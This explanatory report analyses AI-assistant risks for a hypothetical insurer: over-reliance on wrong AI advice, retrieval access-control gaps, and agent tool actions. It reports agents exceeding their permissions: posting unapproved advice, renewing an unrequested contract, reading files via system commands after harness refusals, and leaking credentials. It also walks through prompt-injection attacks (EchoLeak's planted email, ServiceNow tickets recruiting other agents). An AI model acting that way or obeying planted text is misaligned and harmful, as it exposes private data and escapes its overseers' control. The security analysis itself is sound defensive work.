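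In one study, doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for half the doctors. Three assessors scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. The average score was 84.9% for doctors with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% for those with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors' first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

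These averages cover all six cases, and three of the recommendations were sound in both groups. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the drop on those cases would be about twice as large, or 28 points. But half the advice was wrong, which is far more than a doctor would normally see. Twenty hours of training did not prevent the drop, though without an untrained group we can't tell whether the training helped.

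Experience seems to protect people from wrong AI answers more than training does, but the evidence is mixed. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the least experienced mammogram readers were right 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Experienced readers' accuracy fell less, but still considerably. Long use of AI might also weaken the skills that come with experience. In one colonoscopy study in the same review, doctors working without AI found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before AI became routine and in 22.4% afterwards. Sánchez cautions that such findings come from single or limited studies. The colonoscopy study compared two periods, so other changes between them could explain part of the fall.

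AI assistance may still do more good than harm. The same review reports a large Swedish trial in which AI support raised cancer detection in breast screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and reduced the reading workload by 44%. In Cusacovich and colleagues' simulation, doctors who could see the assistant included a correct diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time, compared with 62.3% without it, though at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

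### Which remedies work

The best-supported way to reduce over-reliance is to have people form their own view before they see the answer. Warnings on specific doubtful answers also look promising. General disclaimers and highlighted uncertainty have weaker support, and studies of explanations have conflicting results.

**Disclaimers and uncertainty.** Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people logic questions from a law school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of beans in a jar. Everyone answered alone, then answered again after seeing advice from GPT-4o, some of it good and some bad. One group saw plain advice. The others saw it with a disclaimer telling them to verify it, with the model's least certain words highlighted, or with the final answer removed so that they had to work it out from hints.

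These interventions reduced over-reliance, but mostly by making people rely less on all advice, including good advice. Only the disclaimer helped people tell good advice from bad, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting had the least effect and made people like the advice less. Removing the answer made people better at sticking to their own correct answers, but they took much longer. Participants' confidence tended to rise more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice.

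Highlighting might also have missed the insurer's error. It marks words that the model was unsure of producing, but the outdated limit came from a genuine policy document, so the model might have been almost certain of every word in "used up this year's allowance".

**Explanations.** In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 623 people without medical training judged whether photographs showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a skin cancer. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI's prediction was right for ten and wrong for two. Some people saw only the prediction and the model's confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, a set of similar images, or a written explanation from a language model.

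| What people saw | Change in accuracy, AI right | Change in accuracy, AI wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

(The changes are in percentage points.)

The written explanation comes first in the last column only because the AI was right ten times out of twelve. It made people more likely to follow the AI whether the prediction was right or wrong, even when dermatologists had rated the explanation as poor. The explanations rarely described features that weren't there, but more often cited loose criteria that could fit a harmless mole as well as a cancer, such as one half of the mole not matching the other.

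If an insurer's assistant is right 98% of the time, persuasive explanations would probably improve its average results. The insurer could adopt them for that reason and unknowingly raise acceptance of the wrong answers from 70% towards 95%.

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors on a harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph. The AI helped the doctors most when it gave a prediction with no explanation, and wrong predictions did little harm to their accuracy. The researchers conclude that experienced doctors can check an explanation against what they already know. That may be right, since medical students deferred more to wrong advice on the same task. But the doctors' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time without AI, so they had little accuracy to lose. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial started from a much higher level, and bad advice clearly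 hurt their performance.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 radiologists in the United States were given 20 cases each, with GPT-4's help in one of three formats or with no help. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help. Accuracy was also higher with a diagnosis alone (5.0 points) and with a list of five possible diagnoses (2.5 points), but neither difference was statistically significant.

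When the model was wrong, radiologists followed it most often if it gave a list of possible diagnoses. They adopted the list's incorrect top diagnosis in 63% to 80% of these cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was sound. With step-by-step reasoning, they adopted a wrong diagnosis in about 30% of cases, roughly the same as with no explanation. This is surprising because doctors themselves use such lists to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early.

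A written explanation was the least useful format for the primary care doctors and the most useful for the radiologists. Expertise may explain part of the difference, since the radiologists were working in their own field and could follow the reasoning closely enough to find a flaw. Also, GPT-4 explained its own diagnoses in the radiology study, whereas in the skin study a language model wrote a justification for another model's prediction. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning is also uncertain, because GPT-4 itself was right more often in that format (80%) than when it gave a diagnosis alone (75%). When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the step-by-step format no longer had a significant effect, although this restriction also removed many of the cases where it could have made a difference.

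The most useful explanation for a clerk is probably the line of the policy that settles the question, with its date. She can use it to check the answer, whereas a paragraph of reasoning would mainly encourage her to agree. There is no close equivalent in dermatology or radiology, so the insurer would have to test this itself.

Xu and colleagues also had some participants decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others saw it straight away. When the AI was wrong, both the public and the doctors did worse if they saw its suggestion first. The effect on doctors was particularly strong when the suggestion came with a written explanation, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the researchers suggest an interface should require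 a first diagnosis from the user, then offer the AI's view as a source of further possibilities.

Answering first does not fully prevent over-reliance. Everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment did so, and many still switched to bad advice. It also takes up much of the time the assistant was meant to save. Liu and colleagues add that measures which force people to think can make them rely too little on good advice. The insurer could limit these drawbacks by asking clerks for their own view only when the assistant is about to recommend a refusal. But the request would then reveal the assistant's answer, so the insurer would also have to ask on a random sample of other claims.

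**Warnings about particular answers.** *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a more recent trial posted on the preprint server medRxiv in June, had a similar design to Qazi and colleagues' trial. It involved 72 AI-trained doctors and six cases, with deliberate errors in three of the recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. Half the doctors saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a numerical accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light for each case. The software averaged ratings from three language models from different families.

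Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging because the doctors faced errors serious enough to matter, but the confidence interval is wide and nobody has yet repeated the trial. The design doesn't separate the effects of the test score and the lights. Besides prompting the doctors to pay attention, the lights gave them a second opinion from three other models.

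That second opinion may be less useful outside the trial. The researchers had planted the errors, so there was no particular reason for the other models to make the same ones. When errors arise naturally, several models may make the same one, especially if they are all given the same outdated document. At the insurer, three models given last year's limit would probably agree that the claim was over it, so the light would be green.

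### Meta's exposed data

In March 2026, bad advice from an AI agent caused a security incident at Meta. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum. A colleague used an agent to analyse it, and the agent posted a response without permission, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, which draws on reporting by The Information. When the employee followed the advice, large amounts of company and user data became accessible to unauthorised engineers for more than two hours. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level.

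Meta confirmed that an incident took place but told The Guardian that "no user data was mishandled". This doesn't necessarily contradict the reporting, because unauthorised engineers could have had access to the data without anyone opening or misusing it, but outsiders have no way to check. There is no public account of why the employee believed the advice, so this isn't a proven case of over-reliance caused by an interface.

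Still, the sequence is useful for identifying critical components. Nik Kairinos, head of the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro that the agent needed no privileged access to cause a breach, only a person who trusted its output. The agent's one action was posting to the forum, which an approval prompt might have stopped. But an employee made the change that exposed the data, using their own access. An analyst who listed only the agent's permissions would have concluded that it could post messages, and might have ranked the agent near the bottom.

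### Signs that an interface is critical

An interface is most dangerous when it works normally and presents wrong answers convincingly. It deserves a place near the top of the list if several of these are true:

- Nobody looks at the matter again after the reader has acted. A wrong payment may turn up in the monthly accounts, but a wrong refusal closes the claim unless the patient complains.
- The readers couldn't have answered the question themselves, because they are members of the public, new to the job, or out of practice.
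- A wrong answer looks the same as a right one, with no source, date or sign of missing information.
- Checking takes minutes and accepting takes a click, or managers reward speed.
- People accept wrong answers nearly as often as right ones. The insurer can find out by planting known errors in practice claims.
- People paste in whole answers, seldom edit them, and skip the claim itself. Liu and colleagues found habits like these among the participants who missed the most planted errors. They are only correlations, from a laboratory study of mostly young people, so they are better as a reason to look closer than as a way to judge individual clerks.

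An interface may be critical for one task and harmless for another. If insurance clerks use an AI assistant both to decide claims and to draft thank-you letters to claimants, only the screen that shows coverage decisions needs close attention.

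## What the retrieval system can reach and reveal

The clerk's wrong answer about the yearly limit began when the search put last year's policy terms into the model's input. A search can also return a correct document that the clerk has no right to read. The insurer therefore has to find out which documents the search can reach, who can change them, and where their contents can end up.

### From document to answer

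Retrieval usually has five steps, and the first three happen before anyone asks a question.

1. **Splitting.** Software cuts each document into passages, called chunks, often a few hundred words long.
2. **Embedding.** A separate model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers. Chunks with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. **Indexing.** A database stores the vectors. Many databases link each vector to its close neighbours, so that a search can move from neighbour to neighbour without comparing the question with every chunk.
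4. **Search.** The software turns the clerk's question into a vector too, and finds the chunks with the closest vectors, perhaps the top five.
5. **Insertion.** The software adds the text of those chunks to the model's input, next to the question.

None of these steps checks permissions unless someone builds the check in. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the condition for a safe search as follows:

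{ d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit }

The search may return a document only if its relevance to the question exceeds a threshold and the access policy permits the user to see it. Ordinary vector search checks only relevance.

Suppose the insurer's search runs under a service account (an account for software) that can read all 2,000,000 documents. Without an access filter, a search by an average clerk could return any of 1,850,000 documents she is not allowed to see (all figures for the insurer are invented). If relevance were unrelated to access rights, an average of between four and five of the top five chunks would be forbidden. The real share would be lower, because clerks mostly ask about their own claims. But a search for "earlier decisions on back pain after a car accident" could return files from every department.

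The index also needs protection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) cites research that recovered most of a passage's text from its vector, so anyone who copies the index can read much of the collection. Deleting a record may not protect its contents. The experiments in *Ghost Vectors* (2026) recovered patients' surnames and clinical details from records that the database had marked as deleted but still held in storage.

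### Where access rights get lost

The insurer's document store may check permissions correctly, but problems arise when other software copies the documents or reads them on a clerk's behalf.

The simplest way for a clerk's access rights to go unenforced is for the retrieval system to use a service account, which hides who is making the request, as the shared payment account does. Arceo and Narsing describe the same problem with agents, which often call tools with their own credentials instead of the user's.

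Copied permissions can also go out of date. When software adds a document to the index, it can attach the document's permissions to each chunk. Suppose an insurer indexes 3,000 claims files this way in January, then restricts them to its fraud team in March. Clerks can no longer open the files, but the assistant can still quote the files to them until someone updates the permissions on every chunk.

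Some systems save money with a cache that reuses an earlier answer when someone asks nearly the same question. If a clerk on the mental health team asks about a claimant and a travel insurance clerk later asks something similar, the second clerk gets the saved answer without a search, so the access filter never runs. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend keeping separate caches for groups with different access rights, keeping personal data out of all of them, and deleting a saved answer when a document it cites changes. Model providers also have their own lower-level caches. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers recovered large portions of other users' questions from a provider's cache that several customers shared.

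Stored memory, the notes an assistant keeps between conversations, causes similar problems. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list mixing memory between users as one of the weaknesses of this stage. Even a private memory can contain information its user no longer has the right to see, for example after a clerk moves to another department. Memories can also become false. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) proposes a guard that withholds entries marked as revoked and, when two entries contradict each other, can withhold the older one. If the guard can't establish which is older, it keeps both, so it offers less protection when memories are undated.

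### When users ask for what they may not see

Arceo and Narsing, who work at Red Hat, tested access checks on an open-source system that they help develop. They invented three departments (finance, engineering and legal) that shared a collection of 300 documents, then asked 300 questions about other departments' material. Without access checks, the system returned at least one forbidden passage for 98% to 100% of the questions. With the checks, it returned no forbidden passages. The checks added about 19 milliseconds to a search, while the model took seconds to answer.

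The leakage without checks is unsurprising, since the questions asked for forbidden material and nothing blocked it. The zero leakage with checks is more informative, but it depends on the system identifying each user correctly and every document having the right ownership label, and real labels contain mistakes. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of such defences, reports that one type remained vulnerable when researchers corrupted 5% to 10% of the labels, which at the insurer would be 100,000 to 200,000 documents.

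Arceo and Narsing recommend running the check on the server, because a modified program can skip a check that runs on the clerk's own computer.

The check should also be a fixed rule and not a model's judgement. *ARBITER* (2025) describes a filter that uses a language model to decide who may see what. It was right 85% of the time on synthetic data, and its developers say it isn't ready for deployment.

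Filters can fail even in established products. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search a user's emails, documents and chats. In January 2026, Microsoft found that a coding error was letting it summarise emails labelled confidential, which company policies should have blocked it from reading. According to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, the error affected users' own drafts and sent messages, and Microsoft said that nobody gained access to anything they weren't already authorised to see, so the damage was probably small. But Microsoft was still rolling out the fix on 10 February, about three weeks after it found the problem.

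A working filter can also reveal that a document exists. The specialist site Office365ITPros tested Copilot after the fix with an email about a fictitious project, and Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content (*Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information*, 2026). That may be harmless for a secret project. At the insurer, "There is a psychiatric report on this claimant, but I can't show it to you" would disclose most of what matters, so the filter has to remove the document before the model receives any sign of it.

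### When files were already shared too widely

Suppose a manager at the insurer shared a folder of fraud investigations with all staff in 2019. The folder has an unhelpful name, and no clerk has ever opened it. Once the insurer deploys the assistant, a clerk who asks why a claim is taking so long may get a summary of a fraud investigation into it. The access filter works correctly, because the clerk has permission to read the file.

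Copilot has the same weakness. It shows employees only what they already have permission to see, but that can be a lot, as John (2026) explains in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*. In the fictional sketch that prompted the article, an employee asks Copilot for help with her performance goals and learns that she may lose her job. Michael Bargury of Zenity, an AI security company, says his company has seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had access, according to People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*, which gives no details of the cases.

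The available figures also come from vendors, Syskit and CoreView, which both sell software for managing Microsoft 365. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports a Syskit study in which only 43% of organisations with AI agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permission review. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a CoreView survey in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot for fear of exposing confidential data. Neither survey establishes how often an employee has actually read something damaging.

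The obvious remedy is to correct the old sharing settings. Bargury compares keeping sensitive data away from agents to Whac-a-Mole and would put more effort into detecting exposure and reacting quickly. He is probably right that no review will catch everything, but detection comes after the clerk has read the diagnosis, and the insurer can't undo that. A sensible first step would be to sign in as an ordinary clerk and search for words like "diagnosis", "investigation" and "redundancy".

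### When planted text makes the assistant reveal private material

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider obtain private material through an employee's access rights. The security company Aim Security demonstrated it in January 2025, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs how it worked. The attacker sends the employee an email that reads like an ordinary business request but contains instructions for the assistant. Later, the employee asks Copilot about something internal, and the search returns the email along with private documents. The model follows the instructions and puts private details into a web address in its answer. The employee's software loads that address automatically, which sends the details to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

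Microsoft already had three defences: a classifier to detect planted instructions, a filter to remove outside links, and a restriction on the sites from which the interface could load content. Aim Security found a way past each one. Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the details became public in June, and said there was no evidence that attackers had used it.

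Access checks would not have stopped the attack, because the employee had the right to read every document involved. This limits what the insurer can learn about planted text from Arceo and Narsing's results. They also tried 90 questions containing instructions to override the rules. Without access checks, 62% to 80% of these questions retrieved another department's documents, and with the checks none did. But in those tests the attacker was the person asking the questions, who had no right to the documents.

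Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside text from internal text, filtering both input and output, and strictly limiting what the interface may load. Limiting what the interface loads is probably the most dependable of these for the insurer, because markers around untrusted text don't create a hard separation. An interface that loads nothing from outside blocks the route EchoLeak used to get data out, whatever the model writes. The insurer would also have to check for other ways data could leave, such as links that clerks might click or a tool that sends mail. Blocking these routes wouldn't prevent planted text from triggering actions such as payments, which it can also do.

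Similar flaws have appeared since. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) describes one from June 2026 that could have allowed the theft of sensitive data with one click. *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026), apparently about the same flaw, reports that it exposed company files and authentication codes.

### When false documents change the answers

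Anyone who can add documents to the collection can change the assistant's answers without modifying the model. Darapaneni and colleagues describe how an attacker could write a document that closely matches likely questions, so that the search returns it. An attacker could also add so much matching text that the genuine clause no longer appears in the results.

Suppose someone adds a false notice to the insurer's collection saying that policies no longer cover physiotherapy after an operation. If clerks ask about this 40 times a day, the assistant could recommend up to 40 wrongful refusals a day. A mistake, such as leaving last year's terms in the index, would have much the same effect.

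Clerks may find these answers more convincing than an ordinary error. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) argue that an outdated document or a poisoned index can make an answer look better supported, because it comes with citations. This weakens one of the better remedies for over-reliance, showing the clerk the line of the policy that settles the question, because if the notice is false, the line she sees will be false too. The interface should also show who added the document and when.

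Neither work measured how often such an attack succeeds. The mechanism gives the insurer good reason to find out who can add documents, but the insurer can't use it to estimate how many false documents to expect.

When an answer is wrong, the insurer needs to know whether the search or the model caused the error. Darapaneni and colleagues suggest measuring context recall, which is how much of the information needed for the answer appears in the retrieved passages, and faithfulness, which is how well those passages support the answer.

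| Context recall | Faithfulness | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Any | The search |
| Adequate | Low | The model |
| Adequate | Adequate | Unclear, so a person investigates |

Researchers simulated 600 wrong answers whose causes they had planted, and this rule identified the right cause 91% of the time. The clerk's wrong answer about the yearly limit would count as a search failure, since the current terms were missing from the model's input and a better model would not have fixed it. A false notice is harder to classify, because both scores can look adequate if the search returns it with the genuine clause. In that case, only the person who investigates might spot the problem.

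The insurer also needs a way to remove false documents afterwards. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) recommends recording the source, version and batch of every item in the index. If someone steals the scanning service's password, the insurer can withdraw everything that came from that service without rebuilding the whole index. The withdrawal has to cover related false documents without removing good ones. Backups may also contain the withdrawn items, so the insurer has to keep a list of those items and remove them whenever it restores a backup.

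### One token, and a whole file of passwords

An assistant can also retrieve information by opening files directly, without an index. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes how an engineer asked an AI coding assistant to examine proposed software changes. The assistant needed one access token, a kind of password for programs, to do this. The project's instructions directed it to a configuration file that contained the token along with production passwords, a token for the company's human resources system, and credentials for a business intelligence service.

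The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks and sent the contents to an outside AI service each time. When it worked on a fresh copy of the project without the file, it retrieved all of the computer's environment variables (settings that programs can read), which exposed more passwords. It eventually reported the leak and recommended replacing the credentials.

NordLayer, a security vendor, reported the case after observing it through its own monitoring product. TechRadar doesn't name the company or the assistant involved, and doesn't report that anyone misused the passwords. The account is plausible, but NordLayer benefits from concern about such leaks.

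The company had given the assistant permission to read the whole file, although the task required only one line, so no access check failed. A vault that releases only the requested token would have prevented the leak on all 10 occasions. An assistant at the insurer would have the same excessive access if it could read a claimant's entire medical history to confirm the date of an operation.

### What the access controls stop and what they cost

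| Control | What it stops | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering before search | Requests for forbidden documents | Files shared too widely, planted text, false documents | Permission labels need constant updating |
| Filtering after search | The same, if the filter works every time | The same | Missed documents and slower searches |
| Separate indexes | Leaks between groups, even if a filter fails | Problems within one index | Duplicate storage |
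| Limits per task | Access to anything the task doesn't need | Planted or false text among the permitted documents | Someone must define each task, and some legitimate questions fail |

**Filtering before search** limits the search to documents the user is allowed to see, so the database never returns forbidden chunks. It is the best default if the database supports it and someone keeps the permission labels current.

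**Filtering after search** is easier to build, but it works badly for people who can access few documents. An average clerk is allowed to see 7.5% of the insurer's documents. If relevance had nothing to do with access rights, the search would have to fetch about 67 chunks to leave her with five. Arceo and Narsing fetched five times as many chunks as they needed. They found all the documents they should have in a collection of 100 chunks, but only 0.2% of them in a collection of 50,000. The share fell in exact inverse proportion to the collection's size. This may be a product of their synthetic data, so results on a real collection might be better.

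*HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) used more realistic text, a million rows of Wikipedia articles, with simulated access rights. When the average user could see 3.6% of the collection, splitting the index into overlapping parts made searches up to six times faster than filtering afterwards, but took 1.4 times the storage. When the average user could see 28.5%, even a separate index for each role made little difference to speed. The insurer's 7.5% is closer to the first case.

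A filter that runs after the search is also safer inside the database than in the application's code. In a simulation of 1,000 questions, *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) found leaks in 0.2% when application code did the filtering and in none when the database did. At the insurer's 2,000 answers a day, that rate would mean four leaks a day. But the simulation included deliberate filter bugs, so the rate depends on which bugs the researchers chose.

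**Separate indexes** give the strongest isolation. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, one index per role took 3.5 to 7 times the storage of a single index. One index per combination of roles took up to 408 times as much when a user could hold up to nine roles. Separate indexes therefore suit a small, sensitive group of documents better than the whole collection.

**Limits per task** depend on why someone is asking as well as who they are. *AGL-1* (2026) recommends checking whether a user or workflow may use a document for the requested purpose, and recording the reason for each decision. A physiotherapy claim might need only the 60 documents that make up the policy terms and the claimant's file. A planted instruction could then expose those 60 documents instead of the 150,000 the clerk is allowed to see. The insurer could also require that answers about coverage come only from a collection the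 products team controls, so that a claimant's letter could never count as policy terms.

But a clerk who wants to compare similar claims would get nothing, and people find ways around limits that obstruct their work. In another case NordLayer reported, a company's official connection blocked an AI assistant from some internal pages. An employee asked the assistant whether a new access token would provide another route, and the token did.

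Darapaneni and colleagues, whose main example is also an insurer, filter both before and after the search and put the most restricted documents in a separate index. The claims assistant could do the same, with per-task limits for claims that involve medical files.

### Signs that retrieval is critical

The insurer should look closely at its retrieval system if it finds any of these:

- The search runs under an account with more rights than the person asking.
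- The collection contains things that nobody can make secret again, such as diagnoses, or that are expensive to replace, such as passwords.
- Outsiders can get text into the collection, and the assistant's answers can load outside content or go to someone outside.
- Many people can add or edit the documents that decide claims, and nobody can trace who added what.
- Withdrawn rights take a long time to reach the index, the caches and the stored memory. The insurer can measure this by removing a test user's access to a file and timing how long the assistant keeps answering from it.

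An index is critical if clerks refuse claims based on what it returns, even if it contains only published policy terms and so has nothing confidential to leak.

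## Actions the system can trigger

A false notice in the insurer's index can lead a clerk to refuse a valid claim. If the assistant can also pay claims, a different false notice can cause it to send money before any clerk reads its answer. The amount of harm depends on what the assistant's tools can do and what limits them.

### From text to effect

A payment by the claims assistant takes four steps.

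1. **Proposal.** The model outputs the name of a tool and the details of the request, for example to pay €380 on a physiotherapy claim to a certain account.
2. **Check.** The harness, which is the software that connects the model to its tools, compares the request with fixed rules. At the insurer it rejects any payment above €2,000.
3. **Credential.** The harness attaches a credential, such as a password or an access token. The bank's software accepts this as proof that the request comes from the insurer.
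4. **Execution.** The bank moves the money and returns a result, which the harness adds to the model's input.

The wording of the prompt affects only the first step. If the developers write in the system prompt that the assistant must never pay more than €500, it will request larger payments less often. But a misread invoice or a planted instruction can still lead it to request one, and the harness will pass on any request up to €2,000. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) doubts that developers can rely on such prompts at all, because there are endless ways to phrase a malicious instruction.

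The credential's permissions matter as much as the harness's check. If the credential allows a €50,000 payment, only the harness's rule prevents one, and the rule works only on requests that go through it. Coding agents, which write and run programs on a user's computer, often get around such rules. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes harnesses that refused to open a file with their built-in tool, but the agent then read the same file with an ordinary system command.

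It is therefore safer for the bank to enforce the limit on the credential itself. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, and gives payment thresholds as an example.

Even a narrow credential can permit an action that nobody asked for. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that processes invoices finds that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. The company may well allow payments of that amount to that vendor, but the renewal is a new contract, which nobody asked the agent to sign. OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials that cover only the current task. For the insurer, that could mean a credential for one payment on one claim that expires after ten minutes.

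### What makes an action critical

OpenAI suggests assessing an agent by its "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome it can produce before another independent decision. For the claims assistant, this is far more than €2,000 because nothing prevents it from making repeated payments.

Five properties make an action more dangerous. Each row below compares two actions that an insurer might give its assistant.

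| Property | Less dangerous action | More dangerous action |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | Drafting a letter to a claimant | Sending it |
| Far-reaching | Correcting the amount on one claim | Changing the yearly limit for every claim |
| Fast | Paying one claim when a clerk asks | Working through 500 waiting claims in an hour |
| Sends data out | Searching the claims files | Emailing a file to an address the model supplies |
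| Changes permissions | Looking up who can open a file | Adding someone to the group that can |

A single tool often permits both actions in the same row. The database connector, for example, could change claims as well as look them up. A mail connector that can save drafts can usually send them too.

Changing permissions probably deserves the most caution, because it can remove the limits on every other action. For example, if an assistant can raise its own payment limit, the limit doesn't restrict how much it can spend.

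Getting data out usually takes two actions, reading it and sending it, so the insurer has to examine tools together, as the calendar example showed. OpenAI points out that requiring approval for the email doesn't undo the reading, and the data may still leave by another permitted route.

### The confused deputy

A "confused deputy" is a part of a system that has legitimate privileges and is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list it among the weaknesses of systems that use tools. The claims assistant is a confused deputy if it orders a payment because of an instruction in a claimant's letter, since claimants can't order payments themselves.

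A test of software from ServiceNow, which many companies use to run their help desks, shows how this can happen with several agents. In 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni tested two agents that come with ServiceNow's AI platform, Now Assist. One reads and categorises help-desk tickets, and the other can read, create and update records.

Costello created a user who could file tickets but not read other people's. As that user, he filed a ticket whose description told any agent reading it to first copy the text of another ticket into this one. If the agent couldn't do this, it could look for other agents that could. An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the ticket. That agent recruited a second one, which copied the confidential text into the low-privileged user's ticket, where that user could read it.

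The platform's access rules prevented that user from opening the confidential ticket, but the agents could open it because they ran with the rights of the administrator who had started the task. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to email the contents of records to an outside address and to give a user the administrator role.

Three default settings made this possible. The available models supported "discovery", in which one agent finds others to help with a task. ServiceNow's software put agents from the same chat channel in one team and made each newly published agent discoverable. AppOmni writes that customers often didn't realise their agents were in a team.

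ServiceNow replied that the system was working as intended, according to The Hacker News (2025). The company clarified the risks in its documentation and emailed customers about them, but the feature was still on by default when AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reported on the case. Costello thinks customers should have to turn it on themselves.

The company's reply is narrowly accurate, because the feature is meant to let agents cooperate, but that doesn't make the behaviour safe. In the earlier STPA example, every part also worked as designed, and the system still paid an unconfirmed bank account. Customers who wait for the vendor to announce a fault won't hear about this kind of hazard, because the vendor considers it a feature.

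AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents, so it benefits from concern about them. Its account is still fairly strong evidence that the attack can work, because it describes the test in detail and ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour. It is not evidence that criminals have used the attack.

Costello told AdExchanger that only a human in the loop would fix the problem, but his own article also recommends splitting agents into small teams, so that an agent that reads outside text can't get another agent to change records. The planted text could still mislead the first agent, but an attacker could do much less through that agent. The insurer could similarly give the assistant access to only one claimant's file while that claimant's letter is in its input.

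### Two rules of thumb

Willison's "lethal trifecta" combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot exploited all three. Nobody knows how to make a model ignore planted instructions every time, so Willison advises removing one of the three features. He thinks external communication is generally the easiest to restrict.

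Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state (for example, by altering a record) or communicate externally.

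An agent that needs all three should not operate without supervision, such as human approval or another reliable check.

The claims assistant has all three, since it reads claimants' letters (A), searches medical files (B) and makes payments (C). The insurer could drop C by letting the assistant only recommend payments. It could drop A by having clerks type in the few facts the assistant needs, so that the assistant never reads the letters. It can't realistically drop B, because the assistant can't assess a claim without the file.

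Willison's combination covers only data theft, as he acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). A planted instruction can trigger a wrong payment without revealing anything private. Meta's rule covers more of these cases because it includes changing state.

The ServiceNow test shows two ways to misapply the rules. The first is to check only for email and web access, which might have found no outside communication because the confidential text never left the company's own system. Any place an attacker can read has to count as outside. The second is to assess each agent alone. The agent that categorised tickets had only A and B by itself, but it gained C by calling another agent. The insurer should therefore apply the rules to every group of agents that can call one another.

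Meta's rule also has a gap. Soon after praising it, Willison objected that A and C together can do harm without B. Suppose the insurer puts an assistant on its public website to read visitors' messages and cancel appointments with its medical assessors. Someone could send a message that instructs the assistant to cancel every appointment. Meta might answer that an appointment system is "sensitive", which would bring in B, but then the result depends on how broadly the analyst interprets that word.

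Neither rule addresses ordinary mistakes. Even if the insurer blocks the assistant's access to all outside documents, leaving it with only B and C, the assistant can still read €200 as €2,000 or keep paying for physiotherapy after the treatment has ended. Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems its rule doesn't solve, and calls the rule a supplement to giving each part only the access it needs.

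### What 290 reports of damaged files reveal

Mistakes are common enough to need attention now. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, in which coding agents misused their access to files or had a flaw that would let them do so. Most (205) came from GitHub's pages for reporting software problems, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. Confirmed harm was described in 158 reports, while 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness with no demonstrated harm.

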